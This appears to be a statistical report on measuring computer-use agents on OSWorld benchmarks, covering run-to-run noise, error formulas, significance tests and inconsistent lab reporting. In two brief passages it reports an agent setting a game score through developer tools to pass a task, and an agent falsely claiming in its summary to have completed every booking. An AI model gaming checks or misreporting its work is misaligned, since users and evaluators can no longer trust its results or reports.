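*VeriCUA* (2026) also points to faulty evaluators. It describes a checking agent that explores the computer to find out whether a task is complete. On OSWorld, the agent accepted 28 runs that the official evaluator had failed, and the official evaluator was wrong in about 18 of them. This rate is much higher than in the audit, but all 28 cases were disputed, which makes evaluator errors more likely.

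Dong and colleagues didn't check any runs that the benchmarks had marked as successful. Some of those verdicts may also be wrong, which would make scores too high, so the audit can't show whether OSWorld underrates agents overall.

### Errors that more runs can't remove

Averaging scores over several runs reduces errors that vary between runs, because good and bad luck tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce an error that occurs every time. If evaluators always reject an agent's correct work on ten of the 361 tasks, the score from each full run will be 2.8 points too low, and so will the average over a hundred runs.

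If the constant error is b points and the run-to-run standard deviation is s, the typical error of an average over n full runs is:

√(b² + s²/n)

With a fixed error (b) of 2.8 points and a run-to-run standard deviation (s) of 1.5 points, the typical error is 3.2 points for one run and 2.8 for the average of ten. Averaging a hundred runs would barely reduce it further, so any meaningful improvement would require repairing the ten evaluators.

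The harness can also make an agent fail the same task on every run. *PreAct* (2026), a paper on speeding up repeated tasks, reports four tasks that failed in all five repetitions with both Claude and Gemini, under every setting tested. One was an OSWorld task involving a word-processor macro. The paper attributes the failures to how the harness handles certain interfaces. For example, the text description of the screen the agent receives may leave out a picture. A stronger model could fail the same way with the same harness.

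Aggarwal and colleagues found faults in several widely used tools that send an agent's clicks and keystrokes to the computer. If a tool always gets a particular key wrong, the agent will seem unable to do any task that needs that key.

A constant error does less harm in a comparison between two agents. If the evaluator wrongly rejects the same ten tasks for both, the difference between their scores stays the same. But if one agent happens to use the methods that the evaluator accepts, it will look better than it is.

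Even an evaluator that never changes can make results vary. Suppose an agent responds to "Add a note" with speaker notes in half its runs and a comment in the other half. If the evaluator accepts only one of these, the agent's measured success probability will be 50%, even though a user who would accept either would count every run as a success.

### The same score from different tasks

An agent can get the same total score twice while completing different tasks. *ComponentBench*, the benchmark of individual interface parts, includes a repeat test on 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, completed 146 tasks (52.5%) in each run. But 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, with 24 completed only in the first run and 24 only in the second.

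The exact tie was partly luck. If each of the 48 tasks that changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, the two totals would typically have differed by about seven tasks, or 2.5 points, which is still small compared with 48.

The two totals are identical, but the same data give a pass@2 of 61.2% and a pass^2 of 43.9%, a gap that shows the agent's results are unstable.

The test covered four models, each in two set-ups. No pair of total scores differed by more than 1.4 points, while the share of tasks whose outcome changed ranged from 2.5% to 17.3%. Gemini 3 Flash with the Browser-Use harness was the most consistent. Outcomes changed most often on harder tasks, especially those involving sliders or dragging.

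*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that a minority of tasks causes most of the variation. In five repeats of 87 tasks, a Claude Sonnet model completed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Results varied on 22 tasks and hardly at all on most of the others.

A separate set of repeats used 50 of the same tasks and the same configuration, and 23 of those tasks varied. A random sample of 50 should have contained only about 13 unstable tasks. The sample may have included more of the difficult tasks, or tasks that had looked stable in five runs may have begun to vary.

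## How large a difference must be to count

On the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4%. Each figure comes from one full run, and the gap is about nine tasks out of 361. An agent's results on some tasks change whenever it repeats the benchmark, so some or all of the gap could be luck.

Whether the gap counts depends on what the reader wants to know. One reader may ask whether Fable 5 would still lead if both models repeated the same 361 tasks. Another, choosing a model for an office, may ask whether it would lead on new tasks of the same kind. The second question is harder to answer because luck also affects which tasks the benchmark's creators wrote. A model could lead because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it.

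### The error on the same tasks and on new ones

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out a method for calculating both kinds of error. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool.

Take one task with success probability *p*. A single run scores 1 or 0, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Averaging n runs divides the variance by n, and averaging over N tasks divides it by N:

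same-task variance = E(p(1 − p)) / (nN)

Here E(p(1 − p)) is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. With new tasks, *p* itself would also be different, so the formula gains a term for how much *p* varies from task to task:

new-task variance = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/n] / N

The square root of each variance is a *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Extra runs shrink only the E(p(1 − p)) term, so reducing the Var(p) term requires extra tasks.

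Since pass^2 is the average of p², E(p(1 − p)) is also the distance, described earlier, by which pass^2 falls below the average and pass@2 rises above it:

E(p(1 − p)) = pass@2 − average = average − pass^2

An agent that gains a lot from a second attempt will also have a noisy score.

Both formulas assume that runs are independent, including runs of different tasks within one full run. If a network outage spoils thirty tasks in one afternoon, the score will vary more than the formulas predict.

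The new-task formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the pool. Miller warns about questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. OSWorld's tasks also come in groups, because many use the same program. The grouping matters little if the new tasks use the same programs in the same proportions, but a lot if the reader wants to know how an agent will handle unfamiliar software.

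### A worked example with Agent S3

Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten full runs of 361 tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation, s, of 1.5 points. Since s² estimates the variance of a single run's score on the same tasks, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving a given task, is 361 × 0.015², or about 0.081. Adding this to the average score gives a pass@2 (at least one success in two attempts) of about 70.7%, and subtracting it gives a pass^2 (success in both) of about 54.5%.

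For a single run, the two parts of the new-task variance add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average score. For Agent S3 that total is 0.234, which leaves about 0.153 for Var(p). The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points. The last two columns give the gap that two such agents would reach only 5% of the time if they were equally good, which is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error.

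| Full runs per agent | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks | Gap needed, same tasks | Gap needed, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 5.7 |

Five runs cut the same-task error by more than half but barely change the new-task error. In one of Miller's examples, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and repeated runs can remove up to two-thirds of the new-task variance. For Agent S3 they can remove only about 35%, because the agent gets the same result every time on most tasks.

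Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At a lower temperature, results vary less between runs but more between tasks, because a 60% chance of a right answer may become 100% and a 40% chance may become zero.

The 1.5 points is an estimate from ten runs, which are compatible with a true s of anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. The reliability study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allows a separate check. The gap between the average score and pass^3 equals the average of p(1 − p)(1 + p). Since 1 + p lies between 1 and 2, the average of p(1 − p) must be between half the gap and the whole gap. The gap was 12.2 points for GPT-5, which implies an s of 1.3 to 1.8 points, and 9.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which implies 1.1 to 1.6.

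### Finding a real difference takes more runs

The thresholds in the table protect against false alarms, but testers can still miss a real improvement. If each agent has one run and one agent is truly 4.2 points better, the measured gap will fall below the 4.2-point threshold half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of passing the threshold, the true difference must be about 5.9 points.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates how many runs testers need. It covers coding agents, which attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that involve fixing reported software bugs. Three models were tested in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten full runs of each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The run-to-run standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. One agent averaged 23.9%, but its individual runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

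To detect a true difference of Δ with 80% probability, while keeping false alarms at 5%, each agent needs:

n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × s / Δ)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detection. The table shows how many full runs are needed per agent.

| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
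| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. At $0.72 per task, a full run of Agent S3 on OSWorld costs about $260. Detecting a 2-point difference between two such agents would cost about $4,700, and a 1-point difference about $18,700.

The smallest numbers in the table need some care because the calculation treats s as known. A team with only one run of each agent cannot measure s and must borrow a value from similar agents. The calculation also applies only to the tasks tested. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent is a point better on those 500 bugs, but not that it would be better on another 500.

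Small differences are even harder to detect on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied more between runs of a typical combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers don't carry over to OSWorld, because each run was scored on prediction quality rather than as a pass or fail. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks also averages out much of this noise.

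A single task can distort the total when a benchmark is small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. One task had a difference of 0.300, which adds 0.060 to a five-task average, more than the entire lead. After three repeats of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035.

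### What the leaderboard records

Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results has 110 rows, and only 16 (15%) come from more than one full run. The other 94 are single runs, marked "0.0". Of the 16, seven have two runs, seven have three, and the two plain Agent S3 entries have five and ten. Only two of the twenty highest scores come from more than one run.

Where there are repeats, the standard deviations range from 0.2 to 2.2 points. Both extremes come from rows with two runs, and a standard deviation calculated from two runs can easily be a tenth of the true value or double it. The range therefore doesn't mean that some agents are eleven times as steady as others.

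The standard deviation listed for Holo3-35B-A3B, a model from H Company, shows how unreliable these figures are. It is 2.2 points, from two runs with a mean score of 80.4%. If the 361 tasks are independent, the true standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)/361), where m is the mean score, and that limit is 2.1 points here. The two runs probably differed by an unusual amount, or something affected many tasks at once.

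Pooling all 16 rows, weighted by number of runs, gives a typical s of about 1.25 points. Two single runs would need to differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to count. This average does not show real differences between agents, but it is more reliable than any of the figures based on two runs.

Results for each task give a much better estimate of the noise than total scores do. A task's result changes between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that change estimates E(p(1 − p)). For an agent like Agent S3, about 59 of the 361 tasks should change, give or take seven. That would give s to within about 6%, whereas ten total scores give it only to within about 24%. Two full runs are therefore enough to estimate the noise fairly well, provided that the testers keep each task's results and the tasks are independent.

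### Is Claude Fable 5 better than Claude Opus 5?

The two models' verified runs have the same date, 1 August 2026, and the same 100-step limit, so the comparison is fair. But neither model has a second verified run, so any conclusion about their 2.6-point gap requires an assumption about how much their scores vary between runs. The table shows four possible values for this variation, each applied to both models.

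| Assumed spread | s | Gap needed, same tasks | Chance of a gap of 2.6 points or more between equal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maximum possible at these scores | about 1.9 | 5.2 | 33% |
| The same as Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 22% |
| The leaderboard's pooled average | 1.25 | 3.5 | 14% |
| As steady as GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 1% to 4% |

The last row uses the five repeats by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which only five of 50 tasks had mixed results. If the Claude models are equally steady on all 361 tasks, Fable 5's lead is probably real. But the repeats tested a different model, GPT-6 Astra, on a different harness. Yang and colleagues ran six models three times each on the full task set, and their results imply an s of 1.0 to 1.4 points. With s in that range, Fable 5's lead falls short of the threshold.

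Two models may differ even if the gap between their scores falls short of the threshold. With an s of 1.5 points, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point lead for Opus 5 to a 6.8-point lead for Fable 5. Without other information, the probability that Fable 5 is better on these tasks is about 89%.

Using 4.2 points as a rough guide, we can treat Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 and Opus 5's lead over Muse Spark 1.1 as too small to count. Together, though, they give Fable 5 a 5.3-point lead over Muse Spark 1.1, which is large enough.

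Readers who search a leaderboard for large gaps will find some that are due to chance. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two apparently significant differences on average.

### OSWorld 2.0 has fewer tasks and larger errors

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. At 20% binary completion, one run's score has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/108), or about 3.8 points, as an estimate of the agent's completion rate on new tasks. Two agents scoring near 20% need to differ by almost 11 points before their total scores alone show that one would do better on new tasks.

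The same-task error, s, depends on how consistent the agents are. If run-to-run noise makes up 35% of the total variance, as it does for Agent S3, s is about 2.3 points, and two single runs must differ by about 6.3 points, or seven tasks, for the difference to count. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so the required gap could be larger.

Under these assumptions, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, 20.6% to 13.0%, is probably large enough to persist if both models were run again on the same 108 tasks, but it doesn't establish that Opus 4.8 would lead on new tasks. Opus 4.7's rise from 13.9% to 18.2% when it batched its actions could be due to chance even on the same tasks.

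Partial scores are usually less noisy than pass-or-fail scores, because most runs earn some credit and few earn full credit. Miller notes that the pass-or-fail formula overstates the error for fractional scores. For Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.8 points on the error. Calculating the actual error requires the score on each task.

Running two agents four times each on the full benchmark would cost about $62,000 at $72 per task. If s is 2.3 points, this would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference on these tasks, but it would leave most of the uncertainty about new tasks. Reducing the new-task error to one point at a 20% completion rate would take about 1,600 tasks. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example with a 3-point difference between models.

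### Comparing two agents task by task

Agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If a benchmark happens to contain many difficult spreadsheets, both agents' scores will fall, and the gap between them may hardly change. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task, then analyzing the differences. Its new-task variance is:

[Var(p₁ − p₂) + (E(p₁(1 − p₁)) + E(p₂(1 − p₂)))/n] / N

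Suppose p₁ and p₂, the success probabilities of two agents like Agent S3 on a task, have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Pairing then lowers the gap needed on new tasks from 7.1 points to 4.9 with one run each, and from 6.0 to 3.2 with five runs each. Pairing doesn't reduce the same-task error, because the tasks are already fixed and the agents' random mistakes are unrelated.

In a paired comparison, both systems must attempt the same task under the same conditions. Jarmak rejected one planned comparison because one system received a modified copy of the software project and the other received the original, even though the task had the same name. The same problem can occur in OSWorld if a website changes between two agents' runs.

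McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test are two common tests for paired results. The table below uses invented data to show how many times out of three an agent completed each of eight tasks before and after an update.

| Task | Before | After | Change | Rank of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
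| 5 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 |

McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no result for each task, such as whether the agent succeeded in all three runs. Tasks 2, 3 and 8 changed from no to yes, and task 7 changed from yes to no. The other four tasks did not change, so they don't affect the result. If the update made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Four tosses give a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 about 62% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the update made a difference. For larger samples, the test uses the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of gains and losses. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

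The Wilcoxon test also counts partial improvements. It leaves out tasks that didn't change and ranks the others by the size of the change, with ties sharing the average rank. The five changes of one success share ranks 1 to 5, so each gets 3, and the two larger changes each get 6.5. The gains add up to 25 and the losses to 3. If every change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. This is stronger evidence than McNemar's test gives, because the Wilcoxon test counts the improvements on tasks 4, 5 and 6, which didn't become fully reliable, but 9% is still above the 5% threshold.

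The tests can give different results on real data too. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified OSWorld's instructions, Kimi 2.5's average rose by 4.7 points, which was significant under the Wilcoxon test. But the number of tasks it completed in all three runs rose by only nine, which was not significant under McNemar's test. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 2.9-point rise in the average was not significant, but the increase of 22 in tasks completed in all three runs was.

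McNemar's test also showed that Claude's loss of 20 tasks on the altered desktops was significant, but GPT-5's loss of ten was not. The study's tables contain 48 results from the two tests. Chance alone would probably make two or three of them significant, but 32 were. The overall pattern is therefore convincing, although a single borderline result might not be.

McNemar's test also works with one run per agent, so it could help compare Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Fable 5's nine-task lead could mean that it alone completed 13 tasks and Opus 5 alone completed four. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven slightly less than 5% of the time. The same total scores could also come from a split of 35 to 26, which would be unremarkable. According to Yutori, the OSWorld team publishes recordings of verified runs, so if those include both models' runs, anyone could count the tasks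 that only one model completed.

### When the claim is about a training method

Repeated runs of a trained model measure how much that model's score varies. A paper that proposes a new training method makes a broader claim, that the method tends to produce better models. Training also involves chance, so the same method can produce a good model once and a poor one the next time, and repeated runs of one trained model won't reveal this variation, however many there are.

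Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured this variation for a computer-use agent. They retrained Holo3-35B-A3B to correct specific mistakes on copies of websites such as LinkedIn and Indeed. They then showed it screenshots from new runs where the corrective action was needed and counted how often it took that action.

Results for simple corrections were consistent. Five training runs to teach the agent to stop after placing an order had an average success rate of 97%. Results for teaching it to click a "Remote" filter on the job site varied much more, with success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

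The results of ten training runs on the filter task formed two clusters. About 60% of the runs had success rates near 80%, and about 40% had success rates near 9%. The average is misleading because few runs are close to it. The evidence for two clusters is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

In an earlier draft of the paper, Sahu and Pandey reported no successes in 14 attempts and concluded that this kind of training couldn't fix the problem. They withdrew the claim after repeating the training.

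They also calculated how this much variation would affect a gain of 7.7 points that another research group had reported on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. If success rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 30 points, comparing one run with a true gain of that size to one run without it would favour the wrong method 33% to 44% of the time. With a true gain of 20 points, the comparison would still favour the wrong method 25% to 34% of the time.

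The 30-point figure comes from a very narrow test. The main experiments used one agent and five imitation websites, and the filter-click test used 21 screenshots from six runs. A whole-benchmark score combines many skills, so it probably varies much less. If the standard deviation between training runs were 3 points, a true gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss only about 3% to 4% of the time.

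Sahu and Pandey found almost no variation when they retested the same trained model, but they were repeating single responses to fixed screenshots, so a small difference couldn't grow over a long task. Their result is therefore consistent with the run-to-run differences on OSWorld. When they ran complete tasks, an identical set-up succeeded five times out of five and then failed five times out of five. They traced the change to a server that reloaded the model before every run.

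Variation between training runs matters to a developer who wants to apply a published training method to another model. It doesn't matter to someone choosing between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, because they will use the particular versions Anthropic has already trained.

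## How laboratories report the same benchmark differently

The thresholds for comparing two scores apply only if both agents took the same test under the same settings, which is often not the case for published scores. Laboratories run many of the tests on their newest models themselves and publish the results in launch posts and *system cards*, which are reports on how they tested a model before release. They choose the harness, the task files and the measure, and these choices can change a score by more than chance does.

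### What six laboratories disclose

The table below shows one recent result from each of six laboratories. The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and the second from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The other four come from summaries by Steel.dev, which may leave out details that the laboratories published.

| Laboratory and model | Score | Tasks | Runs | Step budget | Harness | Model used as grader |
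| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0: 77.9% partial, 41.7% binary | August release with extra fixes | Average of five | 500 | Default screen size; batching not stated | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% partial | August release, offline subset | Not stated; best effort level | Not stated | OpenAI's research environment or API | Not stated |
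| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | OSWorld 2.0: 69.2% partial | August release, offline subset | Best of three | 500 | Google's own, with batching | Official evaluator; model not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld 2.0: 66.9% partial, 32.0% binary | August release | Not stated | Not stated | Meta's own | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | OSWorld-Verified: 86.1% | 361 or 369 not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None needed |
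| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | OSWorld-Verified: 82.0% | 361 or 369 not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None needed |

The number of runs is missing from four of the six rows, and only Anthropic's and Google's rows include a step budget. Alibaba's 86.1% was the highest OSWorld score on Steel.dev's list in October 2026, but a reader can't tell whether it is an average, the result of a single run or the best of several.

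A laboratory can also change its practice between documents. The general rule in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* evaluation notes is to report pass@1 and to average several trials on smaller benchmarks. On the OSWorld benchmarks, Google reported a five-run average in May 2026 but the best of three runs in October.

Anthropic discloses the most about its OSWorld 2.0 result, but it gives no margin of error, even though five runs are enough to estimate one. It reports more detail for other benchmarks in the same system card, such as Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that agents complete by calling software tools. For Toolathlon, Anthropic gives pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. Claude Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 80.6% to 77.8% on pass@1 and by 87.0% to 81.5% on pass@3, but both score 73.1% on pass^3. Anthropic could calculate the same three measures from its OSWorld 2.0 runs.

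Testers must also decide how to count runs that the agent had no fair chance to finish. Anthropic reports a Toolathlon score of 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, while the public leaderboard gives 71.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to eight of the leaderboard's 324 runs, in which the harness recorded no work. The leaderboard counts these runs as failures.

Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task where the model's safety filters intervened. The resulting score is right for someone who will use the model with its filters on, but it probably understates what the underlying model can do.

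### Higher scores from the same model

Anthropic first reported a score of 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified for Claude Mythos Preview and later replaced it with 85.4%, according to Steel.dev. R&D World also lists the higher figure. The model hadn't changed, but Anthropic had revised its harness by fixing the tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen and allowing up to 128,000 tokens per turn.

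Both changes could help, because a model that can't enlarge a crowded toolbar may click the wrong icon, and a model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning may never issue its next action. Steel.dev doesn't separate the two effects. Together they raised the score by 5.8 points, or about 21 of the 361 tasks, which is more than a quarter of the tasks the model had been failing.

The revision also changes the apparent progress between models. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 85.0% on the revised harness. That is 5.4 points above Mythos Preview's old score but 0.4 points below its revised one, a difference well within the noise.

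Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar jump. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists it at 72.5%, while Steel.dev reports 78.5% from a later Anthropic system card that used the revised harness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the model independently for their reliability study and measured an average of 70.2%.

Their result for Kimi K2.5 differs even more from the developer's. They measured 50.8%, while Moonshot AI, which developed the model, reports 63.3%. Moonshot's agent used only the graphical interface, so extra tools don't explain its higher score. The difference might come from the prompt, the step budget or how the harness handles the model's output.

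Scores can be close when the settings match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 61.4% over four runs when Anthropic tested it with the official framework and a limit of 100 steps. The benchmark's maintainers got 62.9% from one run with the same limit, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Fixing a harness is legitimate, since a score lowered by a broken zoom tool is a poor measure of the model. But each laboratory mostly fixes its own harness, because it has recordings of its own model's failures and a strong reason to study them. It may not notice a fault that holds back a rival's model. The difference between two laboratories' best scores therefore also reflects how much work each put into its harness.

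Publishing the set-up lets others look for differences in how laboratories ran a benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) lists the environments, prompts and methods behind that model's scores on web and phone tasks, because such scores are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions.

### Five scores for Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 has at least five published scores on OSWorld 2.0.

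| Who ran the test | Tasks | Partial score | Binary completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July | Before the August release | 70.6% | Not stated |
| The benchmark's developers, quoted by OpenAI | August release, offline subset | 70.2% | Not stated |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Anthropic, September | August release with extra fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Probably OSWorld 2.1 | 77.7% | 44.3% |

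Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the July figure as an average over five runs. The first three results differ by only 2.3 points, although the testers and some of the tasks were different.

The two sets of scores from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, are further apart. Its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at each of five effort levels. From medium effort upwards, the two partial scores at each level differ by 4.4 to 9.4 points.

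A later release of the tasks likely explains the difference. *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), a post by Simular, which builds computer-use agents, gives Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.1 as 77.67%, the same as the higher entry at maximum effort.

The number of tasks counted may differ too. The higher binary score is consistent with 43 successes in 97 tasks, and the lower one with 33 in 105. If those counts are right and the missing tasks were scored as failures, the scores would be 39.8% and 30.6%. The first would be close to the 39.6% Anthropic measured in September.

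The choice of source also affects how far Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Source of the two partial scores | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each laboratory's launch figure | 70.6% | 62.6% | 8.0 points |
| Snorkel AI's lower entry for Opus 5 | 68.3% | 62.7% | 5.6 points |
| OpenAI's comparison table | 70.2% | 65.7% | 4.5 points |

Opus 5 leads in every row, but its lead in the first is almost twice as large as in the last. Anthropic's system card uses the first pair of scores, which are its own measurement for Opus 5 and OpenAI's published figure for Sol. Labs often copy a rival's number from its launch post to save an expensive test, but the chart then compares scores that depend on two labs' choices about how to run the benchmark.

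On the offline tasks in OpenAI's table, Sol scores 3.1 points above its launch figure, while Opus 5 scores slightly below its own. The offline tasks may suit Sol better, or Sol may have gained more from the August changes. The models were also tested differently. OpenAI reports its own models' best result at any effort level, while the benchmark's developers ran Opus 5.

Snorkel AI's comparison is probably the fairest, because the same tester ran both models at maximum effort with batched tool calls. Its score for Sol nearly matches OpenAI's launch figure.

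A comparison table can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's table has no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had published 77.9%. OpenAI had a good reason to leave that score out, because Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. OpenAI also states in a footnote that the Claude scores in its table use the official settings. But someone who reads only the table will see GPT-6 Astra in first place and may not realise that a strong competitor is missing.

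### Tasks that change after release

OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, and its developers revised the tasks and grading in August. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on the August version, with the developers' later corrections and further fixes Anthropic had reported to them. It also re-ran two older models under the same conditions.

Opus 5's partial score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Anthropic's earlier tests had used the same step limit, screen size and grading model, so the changed tasks and scripts most likely explain the increases.

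Anthropic warns that the new results aren't directly comparable with those from earlier releases, but leaderboards list them together. Yutori's OSWorld 2.0 list shows Fable 5.1 7.3 points ahead of Opus 5, but it compares one model's new score with the other's old score. On the same task files, Fable 5.1 leads by 2.5 points, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement comes from changes to the benchmark.

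Revisions can lower scores too. In one task, the agent must reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game. According to Simular, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped playing, opened the browser's developer tools and set the score to 150 directly. The original evaluator accepted this, but the current one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

Correcting a faulty task makes a benchmark more accurate, but it can also favour the laboratory that corrects it. A laboratory that looks for faults by studying its own model's failures will mostly find the ones that lowered that model's score. Rerunning Opus 5 and Fable 5 makes the comparison among Claude models fair, but it doesn't measure how much a GPT or Gemini model would have gained from the same fixes.

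The original OSWorld has the same problem over a longer period. Epoch AI calls the edits that continued after the July 2025 repair "highly atypical" for a benchmark that isn't meant to change continuously. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, later models score higher without being more capable.

Suppose a third of the roughly 36 tasks edited since the repair were impossible before they were edited. A new model that completes those 12 or so tasks will score 3.3 points higher than it would have on the old files.

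Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. One task is to find rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its evaluator also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Another evaluator checks only that the agent has made a spreadsheet's cells smaller, so it would accept a zoom level of 10%, which is too small to read.

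Changes to live websites can lower scores. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on current data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Its evaluator checks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so every agent will fail the task if TripAdvisor rearranges the page.

Epoch AI therefore considers comparisons over time uncertain. OSWorld scores have risen from below 10% to above 80%, which is far too much for task edits to explain, but a gain of three or four points between models tested six months apart could come entirely from changes to the benchmark.

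### What a partial score of 73% means

In August 2026, Simular announced that its agent Sai had achieved "a 73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. The 73% was a partial score. Sai's binary completion rate was 28.25%, which means it fully finished about 30 of the 108 tasks.

In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, an article on a small trade news site, Cross (2026) took the higher figure to mean that agents could handle "roughly three-quarters of defined operational tasks" without human intervention, and then discussed the cost of dealing with the remaining 27%. But Sai left something wrong or unfinished in about 72% of the tasks.

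The two measures are related. If *b* is the share of tasks the agent finished and *u* is the average credit it earned on the others, then:

partial score = b + (1 − b) × u

Sai earned about 62% of the credit on its unfinished tasks (*u*). Claude Opus 4.8, with a binary completion of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, earned about 43%. A partial score of 73% could come from an agent that finished 73% of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest, which is Cross's reading and the most favourable one possible. Without other figures, the same score could also come from an agent that finished no tasks and earned 73% of the credit on each.

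Simular gives an example of partial credit in which the agent has to work out which vaccinations a patient still needs and book them. Sai made all four bookings and scored 1. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked a rule about the spacing of hepatitis B doses, booked three and scored 0.4, though it claimed in its closing summary to have booked everything.

Under binary completion, Opus 4.7 would score 0. The three bookings have some value, but only to a user who discovers that the fourth is missing. The agent's own summary can be wrong, so someone would have to check the tasks it finished as well as those it didn't, and even the 28.25% isn't a share of work that Sai could do unsupervised.

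Like Cross, Anthropic used the wrong term in its July system card, which called Opus 5's 70.57% a "first-attempt success rate". The September card reports partial and binary scores separately, which shows that figures around 70% are partial scores.

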